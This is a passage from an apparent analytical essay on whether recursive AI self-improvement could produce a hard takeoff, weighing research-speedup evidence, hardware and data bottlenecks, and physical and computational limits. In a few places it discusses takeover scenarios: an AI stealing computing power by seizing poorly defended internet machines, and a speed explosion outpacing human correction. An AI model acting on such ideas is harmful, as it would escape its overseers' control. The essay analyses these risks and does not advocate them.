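The same survey would change the calibration's result. The Indian Express reports that the 12-fold estimate was double the one employees gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, the method that gave 9% per point would now give more than 15%, and Anthropic would pass. METR considers these surveys very weak evidence because employees answered quickly and informally, so this mainly shows how little we can conclude from the calibration.

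METR's own result has weaknesses too. The index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, though according to Infobae it has no confidence in that conclusion.

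### Short tasks at OpenAI

Naam's other evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and the task length for 80% success was similar in July 2026 to the average for the first seven months of the year. Based on benchmark scores, Naam would expect GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. A system that improves itself without people would have to complete long chains of such tasks. If it succeeded at each task 86% of the time and could not correct its mistakes, it would complete ten in a row only 22% of the time.

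The comparison is weaker than it looks because the four-hour figure is extrapolated from a rule of thumb and the two sets of tasks differ. Researchers also choose which tasks to give a model, and if they give a better model harder problems, its success rate can stay flat while it does more useful work. A researcher who steps in for five minutes of a day-long task has still saved most of a day. The records are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's models cannot yet work alone for long, but weaker evidence that they add little to the pace of research.

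### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could run a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, time on graphics chips and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference.

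They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had managed the engineering by themselves, apart from a software bug the team had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' judgement was much worse. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, using small experiments that could not support such conclusions, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work. AI reviewers inside the system rejected every draft and identified many of the problems the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats, and both left more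 than half of their credit unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, although that agent used up its credit in just over two days.

In this case the AI reviewers seem to have been better than the researcher, which a system needs in order to learn from its own output. But since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

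Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core team says it doubts that runaway self-improvement will happen soon, which may have influenced its choices. METR's investigation covers newer models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research likewise contains many easy discoveries that can be found through persistence.

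Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that faster progress may not require open-ended research, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the companies' work is improving a clearly defined score. If most of it is, the loop could sustain itself without the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Models would improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient, but might improve much more slowly at work that is hard to check or at learning in an unfamiliar setting.

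## How fast could a system get knowledge and hardware from outside?

The objection rules out a hard takeoff only if outside knowledge and hardware arrive slowly, and some of each can arrive very quickly. An AI can read a library in days, and a company can rent a data centre within a month. Other knowledge has to wait for an experiment to finish, such as an 18-month drug trial, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

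### Content or inference?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast a system could get knowledge from outside in a series of blog posts, mostly from late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to dominate most industries when it emerges. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan could work.

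The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved it. He thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

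Hanson took a similar view of minds. He found it plausible that, as Douglas Lenat believed, AI researchers overrate architecture and a system sooner or later needs content. Lenat, whose programs AM and Eurisko had stalled, tried to supply that content with Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his programmers but could not upgrade their brains, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence.

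He also thought that people extract very little from the evidence they have. According to *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a summary of one of his 2008 posts, even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, and a large team of physicists and cryptographers studying a message from space bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. In a passage quoted in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

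The apple is a poor example. Three heights measured at equal intervals are just enough to calculate an acceleration (h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃, all divided by the square of the interval). But any three heights fit some constant acceleration, so the heights alone can't show that the acceleration was constant. The frames contain other clues, such as shadows and bent grass. But Einstein's predictions for an apple differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which is far too little for a webcam to detect. A superintelligence might think of general relativity, but it would need other evidence to justify believing it.

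The actual history supports Yudkowsky more. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915. A better reasoner might have found the explanation decades earlier, without new observations. But testing whether the Sun bends starlight by the predicted amount had to wait for the eclipse of May 1919.

Language models have since provided some support for each side. As Hanson would have expected, they needed an enormous amount of content, which millions of people had already built up slowly. But nobody had to enter it by hand, and a general learning method could absorb it in a training run of weeks or months.

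### Training and culture

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and later studied how the brain works, thinks a rapid intelligence explosion will never happen. In remarks quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, he says experience and training largely define intelligence, so a machine would need training in each field, which takes time.

The reply printed there is that an AI spread across the internet could learn from billions of copies at once and share each lesson almost immediately. An AI that has learned accounting can pass the whole skill to a copy. As Hall points out, each person has to start again, taking years to grow up and about another decade to become an expert in a field.

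How much time a system could save by running many copies of itself depends on the skill. If learning a skill takes 10,000 hours of separate practice problems, 10,000 copies could work through them in an hour, plus the time needed to combine what they learned. More copies help much less when each lesson depends on how the last decision turned out, as when a company has to wait a year to see the results of a new strategy.

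The same page quotes a related argument from Hanson, who compares a mind to a city. He argues that both have so many interdependent parts that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole, so they improve gradually. The reply is that an AI doesn't need to redesign the whole if it can make thousands of small improvements quickly. That is a good answer if the AI can also test the improvements quickly.

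François Chollet, creator of the Keras deep-learning library, argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings, because human abilities fit the human body and environment, and a child who grows up outside human culture turns out radically different. He also says that no individual has designed an intelligence in a lifetime, although billions have had the chance. Commenters on his essay in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* point out that this last argument would rule out solving any problem that is still unsolved.

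Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats random search when averaged over all possible problems. But that average includes worlds of pure noise, and the actual world has patterns that a learner can use. Another commenter mocks the claim that a better brain is useless without a better environment, comparing it to saying that a faster processor can't speed up a computer without a new keyboard.

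The joke applies only to some tasks. A faster processor helps a great deal with calculating a budget, but not if the computer spends most of its time waiting for someone to type. One critic rejects nearly everything else in Chollet's essay but accepts his point about bottlenecks, for example that collaboration gets harder as more people join. A language model's training data already contains much of human culture, so dependence on culture slows the model only where that culture is unwritten.

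### What nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects that fully automating AI research will not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything, because AI companies lack the data to practise most skills. Programming is unusual because public code is a record of the work itself. For most other jobs there is only advice and commentary, and training on that is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion, which Claude isn't great at playing even though it can write persuasive strategy advice for it.

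More efficient learning would not solve this, because an AI that needs a thousandth as many examples still needs some. Reed doubts that simulation would either, since the AI would have to know how the real task works before it could simulate it. Some of the information doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows how customers will react to a new product until they see it, and often the customers don't know either.

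One could reply that an AI could invent a learning method good enough to master each new job within minutes. Reed answers that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to compare them on. This seems too pessimistic, because the researchers could hold back some subjects from training and measure how fast each method learns them. Such tests would be imperfect, but Reed gives little reason to think they would be useless.

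Reed's argument also depends on deployment being slow. He guesses that without the internet, teaching AI to program as well as it does now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. If a new field needed 20 billion hours of practice, ten million copies of an AI working around the clock would finish in 2,000 hours, or 83 days. This assumes that an hour of AI practice is worth an hour of human work, that customers provide the tasks and share the results, and that the results come back quickly. The last two assumptions fail for many of the jobs Reed has in mind, such as raising money for a company or negotiating with an armed group. They might hold for customer service or bookkeeping.

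### Reading and experimenting

At Hall's speed of one book a second, a single sped-up AI would need about 116 days to read ten million books. A thousand copies could divide the books among themselves and finish in under three hours. Recorded knowledge therefore sets almost no limit on a takeoff, unless it is secret or was never digitised.

Physical experiments can take a long time however fast the system thinks. The main trial of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, gave about 1,800 people either the drug or a placebo for 18 months. It began in March 2019, and the companies announced the result in September 2022. An AI might have recruited the patients faster and analysed the data in minutes, but the disease would still have needed the 18 months to progress. Hall estimates that the same sped-up AI could produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. At that rate,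 it could do almost forty lifetimes of thinking during the treatment period and still not know whether the drug worked.

An AI with better inference could also choose more promising drugs, run many trials at once, or find an early change in the blood that reliably predicts the outcome. But someone would have to run a long trial to show that the early sign was reliable, unless old data already showed it.

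How much this slows a takeoff depends on what the AI needs to be good at. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI research mostly needs computer experiments, which are limited by compute rather than biology. An AI could become vastly superhuman at both while still waiting for results in medicine. Making better chips would also require waiting for physical tests.

### Running more copies

The quickest way for an AI to get more computing power is to use machines that already exist. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. Finding free chips to run it on is harder. Hall noted in 2007 that the largest supercomputers had "strong previous calls on their time", and today's AI chips are already in use for serving customers, training models and running experiments.

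A company can reassign the chips it owns almost at once. If it uses a fifth of them to run AI researchers, switching over the rest gives it five times as many. It can do this only once, and it would have no chips left for customers or experiments.

An AI could also steal computing power. Yudkowsky suggested in the 2008 debate that one AI might take over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Scattered home computers would be poorly suited to training a large model, which requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over very fast links. They would be more useful for running copies of a small model.

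### Buying hardware

In *Singularity, part 3* (Foresight Institute, 2009), Hall argues that an AI would do better to earn money and buy its improvements than to build everything itself. He guesses that about 30,000 people were working on AI and related sciences, and that together they improved the field as fast as Moore's law improved chips. On these assumptions, one human-level AI working alone would improve itself by only about 0.002% a year. It would be much better off working as an accountant and spending its salary on new computers.

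Hall thinks that even an AI that is good at designing hardware should sell its designs and buy software from others. He expects this to remain true as the AI improves, because suppliers such as Intel can also use AI to make better chips. Even if the AI spent all its time on itself and the field needed only 300 researchers instead of 30,000, it would still improve by only 0.2% a year.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* uses a formula to analyze a similar choice. In its model, an AI's intelligence is I = ln(S × H), where S is the quality of its software and H is the amount of hardware. The AI can buy hardware but has to write its own software. Because ln(S × H) = ln S + ln H, doubling either one adds the same amount to its intelligence. The AI should therefore earn money for hardware while doubling its hardware takes less effort than doubling its software, and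 do research when the reverse is true.

Hall's argument is persuasive for a single human-level AI. It is weaker for a company that can run 300,000 copies, which would outnumber his whole research community ten to one. His assumption that suppliers keep up also fails if the company keeps its best model to itself. But the company would still find it hard to replace all the firms that make chips, memory, lenses and power equipment, so the advice to trade looks right, at least for hardware.

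Trade doesn't have to be slow, either. Hall imagined all 30,000 researchers handing their work and salaries to AI copies, which would improve their own software and rent more computing power each year as prices fell. Their number would grow about 3.3-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 5 billion researchers after a decade. Hall called this an upper bound on self-improvement, but by one measure people have already exceeded that growth rate. Ho and colleagues' figures for 2014 to 2023 imply that the effective compute used to train language models grew about 14-fold a year. Hall had assumed the researchers' income would stay fixed, whereas AI companies spent far more money each year.

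#### How much is there to buy?

Spending on AI hardware is still growing fast. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, took in $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July, 106% more than a year earlier, with $89 billion of it from data centres. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, up 77%. If each dollar buys at least as much computing power as it did a year ago, the amount sold each year is roughly doubling.

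Doubling the world's stock of AI chips in a year is very fast for an industry but slow for a hard takeoff, because the stock grows by only about 41% in the first six months. One company could expand its own stock faster by outbidding the others, but a $30 billion order would use up a month of Nvidia's data-centre sales at $1 billion a day. Renting chips that are already running is quicker, if their owners are willing to give them up.

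Shortages of memory and electricity can delay a hardware expansion even when the buyer has the money. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips need, said in October 2025 that customers had already booked its entire output for 2026. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Connecting that much new power can take years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically asked to join the grid nearly five years earlier.

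Developers can avoid some of this wait by generating their own power. xAI says it built the first Colossus in 122 days in 2024, using an old factory in Memphis, and it brought in gas turbines to help power it. So a determined company can put a large number of chips to work in about four months if the chips and turbines already exist.

### Designing and building more

To go beyond the existing supply, AI has to improve the chips or build more factories. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates these from software improvements because each of the three feeds back into AI progress after a different delay.

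| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and the tools around a model | About three months to train a new leading model, much less for post-training |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways of making them | Many months to adapt the factories and make enough chips |
| Chip production | Uses robots to build and run factories, mines and transport | Years to build a new factory |

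The delay in chip technology comes mostly from the size of the existing stock. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's sales that it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist. If an AI designs a chip that is twice as fast and the factories switch to it today, then after a year the old stock supplies one unit of computing power and the new chips two, for a total of three. With the old design the total would have been two, so the new design has raised the world's computing power by only half. After three months, the gain is a fifth. A company could get more out of the new chips by reserving them for its own largest training runs.

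Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first. Hardware takes longer, partly because knowledge about it is slow to acquire. Much of the expertise in chip making passes from master to apprentice at companies other than the AI developers, which leaves little data to train on, and judging the results requires physical tests. Chip production comes last because it also needs advanced robots.

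They put the chance that the software loop alone would keep accelerating at about 50%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Adding improvements in chip technology raises this to about 75%, and adding chip production raises it to about 90%. The evidence for chip technology is fairly good, since each doubling of hardware research has historically brought about five doublings in computing power per dollar. For production, they reason that doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, unless raw materials run short.

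The additions from outside that make acceleration more likely also take the longest to arrive. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. AI might shorten the work considerably, but even a factory built three times as fast would take more than a year, and it would have to compete with other factories for chip-making machines.

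### What could arrive within months

New chip factories, most new grid connections and long medical trials currently take years. Reading, practice at jobs that give quick feedback, copying and retraining models, and taking over existing chips can all happen within months. The first chips of a better design could also arrive within months, but they would take longer to make up much of the total supply.

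As a rough calculation, suppose that within six months a company moves from using a fifth of its chips for AI research to using all of them, rents as many again, and adds 41% through ordinary purchases. It would then have about 14 times as much computing power for research. To raise its effective compute 1,000-fold, it would still need software about 70 times as efficient. At the recent pace of roughly 3-fold a year, that would take almost four years, so software progress would have to run nearly eight times as fast as usual to get there in six months.

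## What do physics and computability rule out?

A thousandfold gain in effective compute within six months would require much faster software progress than today's, but it would not break any law of physics. Physical laws limit how many operations can be performed with a given amount of energy or matter, and today's chips are far below those limits. Some problems are also mathematically impossible for any computer to solve, whatever its size.

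### Energy, mass and the speed of light

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The heat is unavoidable because the laws of motion never destroy information. When a computer erases a bit, the information passes into the random motion of nearby molecules.

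Ordinary logic gates erase bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different input pairs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that most processors discard as much as one bit per gate in every clock cycle.

A computer can in principle avoid most of this loss. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any calculation can run in reversible steps, which erase nothing, and engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy. But correcting errors still erases bits, so a real computer will always give off some heat.

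Energy also limits computing speed. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann proposed a maximum of mc²/h bits per second for a computer of mass m, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. This is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram. Physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's limit for a computer with energy E is 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is h/2π. If a kilogram of matter puts all of its energy into computing, the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change the total rate.

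Nobody expects to build such a machine, because its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees and correcting its errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives off. Lloyd's more realistic design stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and performs about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives stricter limits, which lower this figure to about 10³⁹ for operations done one after another.

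The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can exchange results. A signal needs at least 3.3 microseconds to cross a data centre one kilometre wide, and a chip running at two gigahertz completes about 6,700 cycles in that time. Large computers are therefore best at work that can be split into nearly independent parts. But the delay hardly matters over days or months, since a million successive crossings take about three seconds.

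### How close are today's chips?

Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, draws about 1,000 watts and performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 150 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

That comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because one arithmetic operation involves many bit operations. To multiply two 16-bit numbers, a chip multiplies their 11-digit binary fractions, which takes 121 AND gates and about a hundred small adders of roughly five gates each. Handling exponents and rounding brings the total to around a thousand gates. If each gate erases one bit, the minimum energy is about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the B200 uses about 150,000 times as much.

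Today's chip technology, CMOS, will probably stop improving well before that. It uses much of its energy to move data, which Landauer's limit doesn't cover. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. The paper's central estimate is that CMOS can become about 200 times as energy-efficient as it was in 2023.

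| Limit | What it limits | Possible gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS technology (from 2023) | Operations per joule | 200-fold | 7 to 8 |
| Landauer's limit, ordinary gates | Operations per joule | 150,000-fold | 17 |
| One bit per atomic nucleus | Operations per second per kilogram | 4 × 10²¹-fold | 72 |
| Lloyd's limit | Operations per second per kilogram | 2 × 10³²-fold | 108 |

The last two rows are based on the assumptions that a B200 with its mounting weighs about a kilogram and that each arithmetic operation is equivalent to a thousand bit operations. Energy would become scarce long before mass did. A computer that performed 10⁴⁰ operations per second and erased a bit in each would give off about 170 times as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth.

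More efficient CMOS chips could not alone provide a thousandfold gain on a fixed supply of power, because that takes ten doublings and the chips would reach their efficiency limit first. Processor efficiency doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, and at that pace even reaching the CMOS limit would take about 12 years from 2023.

More electricity would allow more computing even without better chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that AI could take about 100 times its present share of the world's electricity, and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would give AI 300,000 times as much power. Solar power in space could multiply that by another billion. None of this could be built within months, so in a hard takeoff construction time would matter much more than the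 physical limits.

### How much better could software get?

Physics gives little guidance about the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought uses a range of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ for remaining software gains. That range includes an estimate that AI could eventually learn 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times as efficiently as the human brain. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a gain of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ would equal four to ten years of progress at that pace.

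To reach this estimate, Davidson asked relevant experts how a system could learn more efficiently than a brain and how large each gain might be, then had others review the results. Some of the estimated gains have a rough basis. For example, people receive little training for the size of their brains, and only a small part of what they see and hear is relevant to their work. Others are closer to pure guesses, such as 3-fold to 300-fold from better data and 3-fold to 30-fold from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm.

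One critic asked why the last figure could not be 300-fold or three million-fold, since known physical limits barely constrain it. Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty is wider than the simulation's range, and the paper now calls the limit "a massive remaining uncertainty". He still considers the estimate informative, partly because many technologies have gained less than ten orders of magnitude. Research might therefore stop producing enough improvement to justify the effort well before software reaches its limit.

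The critic is right that the upper end is arbitrary, but raising it would make a very large explosion more likely. The lower end matters more to a sceptic of a hard takeoff, who would have to argue that software can improve by much less than 10⁶. Even a total gain of 10⁶ is 20 doublings, twice as many as a thousandfold gain needs. The evidence for the lower end is also mostly expert guesses.

### What a ceiling does to growth

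Ten orders of magnitude is only about 33 doublings (log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33.2), so accelerating growth can reach a limit that far away quickly. Growth before then depends on how the limit takes effect.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that growth could level off, as a population's growth does when it runs out of room. In the simplest case, the growth rate is multiplied by 1 − A/K, where A is the present level and K is the ceiling. At a thousandth of the ceiling, growth is only 0.1% slower than it would be without one. At a tenth of the ceiling, after about 30 of the 33 doublings, it is 10% slower.

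Improvements could also get harder from the start. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with the factor (1 − x/X)^β, where x is the progress so far, X is the limit and β controls how steeply research gets harder. If β is 1 and the limit is 33 doublings, research becomes half as productive after 16 or 17 doublings.

Even this has little effect on strongly accelerating growth if the ceiling is distant, though it can greatly delay growth that is barely accelerating. If the growth exponent is 1.6 and the first doubling would take six months without a ceiling, software improves a billionfold in about 19 months instead of slightly under 18. Growth keeps accelerating until software is two or three doublings from the limit. With an exponent of 1.1, the same ceiling lengthens the time from six and a half years to about 12, and growth starts to slow with 14 doublings still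 to go. According to the paper, a major scientific advance could move the limit, so a slowdown need not be permanent.

Other limits could be much lower than those set by physics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, missing training data, and flaws in the AI that started the process. For example, a system might reach the limit of what neural networks can do and be unable to invent anything better.

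Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) work out in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* when limited resources rule out runaway growth, which they define as infinite growth in finite time. They test for it by checking whether the times needed for successive small gains add up to a finite total. A cap on power can guarantee that the total is infinite. For example, if the cap keeps capability from rising by more than ten units a year, gaining a thousand units will take at least a century.

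This guarantee doesn't rule out a hard takeoff, because a hard takeoff doesn't need infinite growth. A 100-megawatt data centre full of B200s performs at most about 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per second. With the same power, chips at Landauer's limit would perform 150,000 times as many. A power cap could therefore pass the test as safe and still allow an enormous rise in capability. Jafari and colleagues also measure capability by how close a system's errors are to the lowest possible level. Capability measured this way reaches its maximum when no avoidable errors are left, so it couldn't become infinite even with unlimited power.

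### Problems that better hardware cannot solve

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Mathematicians rank such unsolvable problems in levels. Turing's problem is on the first level because a computer can confirm a "yes" by running the program until it stops. The problem of whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs is on the second level, called Σ₂. A computer would need an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question on the first level, to confirm a "yes" to that problem.

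The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann uses these levels to argue that AI will not rise far above people. As Yampolskiy summarises the argument, human-level intelligence reaches at most the Σ₂ level, and a machine could go higher only with information that no machine can compute. But Wiedermann accepts that future machines will solve the problems people can solve, much faster and more reliably. That is most of what a hard takeoff requires. An AI that did a decade of human research in a week would be extremely dangerous even if people could, in principle, solve every problem it solved.

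Chen and colleagues describe a recent proof that, under certain modelling assumptions, a system can't reach a higher level by revising itself a finite number of times without something like a reliable outside oracle. They conclude that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims. But these levels, like the earlier proofs about self-modification, ignore running time. A home computer from 1990 is on the same level as today's largest data centre, because with enough time and memory it could do any calculation the data centre can.

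Many other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Suppose a puzzle has a number of yes-or-no choices and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations in its history, too few to try every combination of 400 choices. If a computer can handle 90 choices in a year, one ten billion times faster can handle only about 123.

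Yampolskiy infers that for such problems, better answers will come only from more hardware, not from higher intelligence. This goes too far, because a better method can find a much better approximate answer on the same computer, as researchers have shown with route planning. His argument works best for problems whose exact best answer is already known, such as checkers, because higher intelligence can't improve on perfect play.

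He also argues that a system would need all of its memory to hold a model of itself, leaving no room to record what the model does. But a system doesn't have to simulate all of itself to improve. It can test a new version of one component, or run a whole copy of itself on another machine.

None of these limits is known to apply only to machines. Nobody has shown that a human can solve an uncomputable problem, and people can't try every combination of 400 choices either. The human brain is also evidence of what physics allows. It runs on about 20 watts, and the estimates Hutter cites put its computing power at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. If they are right, it performs roughly 20 to 200 times as many operations per joule as a B200. By Landauer's formula, 20 watts could erase almost 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, so the brain is probably far from the physical limit too.

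### Faster or more intelligent?

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. If a simulated society and its surroundings both ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice no change except that the outside world had slowed down. If more computing power were used to add members, each member would be as intelligent as before, although the society might invent things faster.

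The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes a similar point, cited in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), that speeding up a dog's thinking will never enable it to beat a decent human at chess. The example is less reassuring about an AI that already does research as well as people, since at the speed Hall calculated it could do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hutter suggests that outsiders with good enough technology could record a fast society and replay it in slow motion, but by then it would be too late to correct anything. A speed explosion could therefore outpace outside correction even if no individual system was more intelligent than a person.

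Hutter considers an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware implausible, even with better algorithms, but he gives no supporting calculation. Later estimates of software progress are better evidence, although some of that progress depended on increases in computing power.

He also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and he scores it from zero to one. AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent, has the highest score. It considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but real systems could get ever closer to it.

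A maximum score doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because the scale is partly a matter of choice. If a chess program's score I rises steadily from zero to one, the rescaled score 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity at the moment play becomes perfect. Hutter doubts that this would count as a real explosion, but he notes that a tiny difference in score could decide which of two competing agents survives.

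In his "RSI Convergence Theory", Yampolskiy predicts that all self-improving systems that aim for superintelligence will end up with the same design, a practical approximation of AIXI. The theory relies on these systems shrinking their code to gain speed, which is doubtful because a short program can take far longer to run than a long one. Yampolskiy lists cases where the theory fails, for example if intelligence has no upper limit, or if it has one but several equally short programs reach it. Systems could also get stuck at different levels below the limit. He thinks even systems with a final limit have "plenty of room for improvement".

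The room for improvement above human level matters more for a takeoff than whether a maximum exists. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but he can't rule it out. The answer probably varies by task. Nobody can improve on a careful human at tic-tac-toe, but the best chess programs are hundreds of rating points ahead of any human champion. Nobody knows whether AI research is more like tic-tac-toe or chess in this respect.
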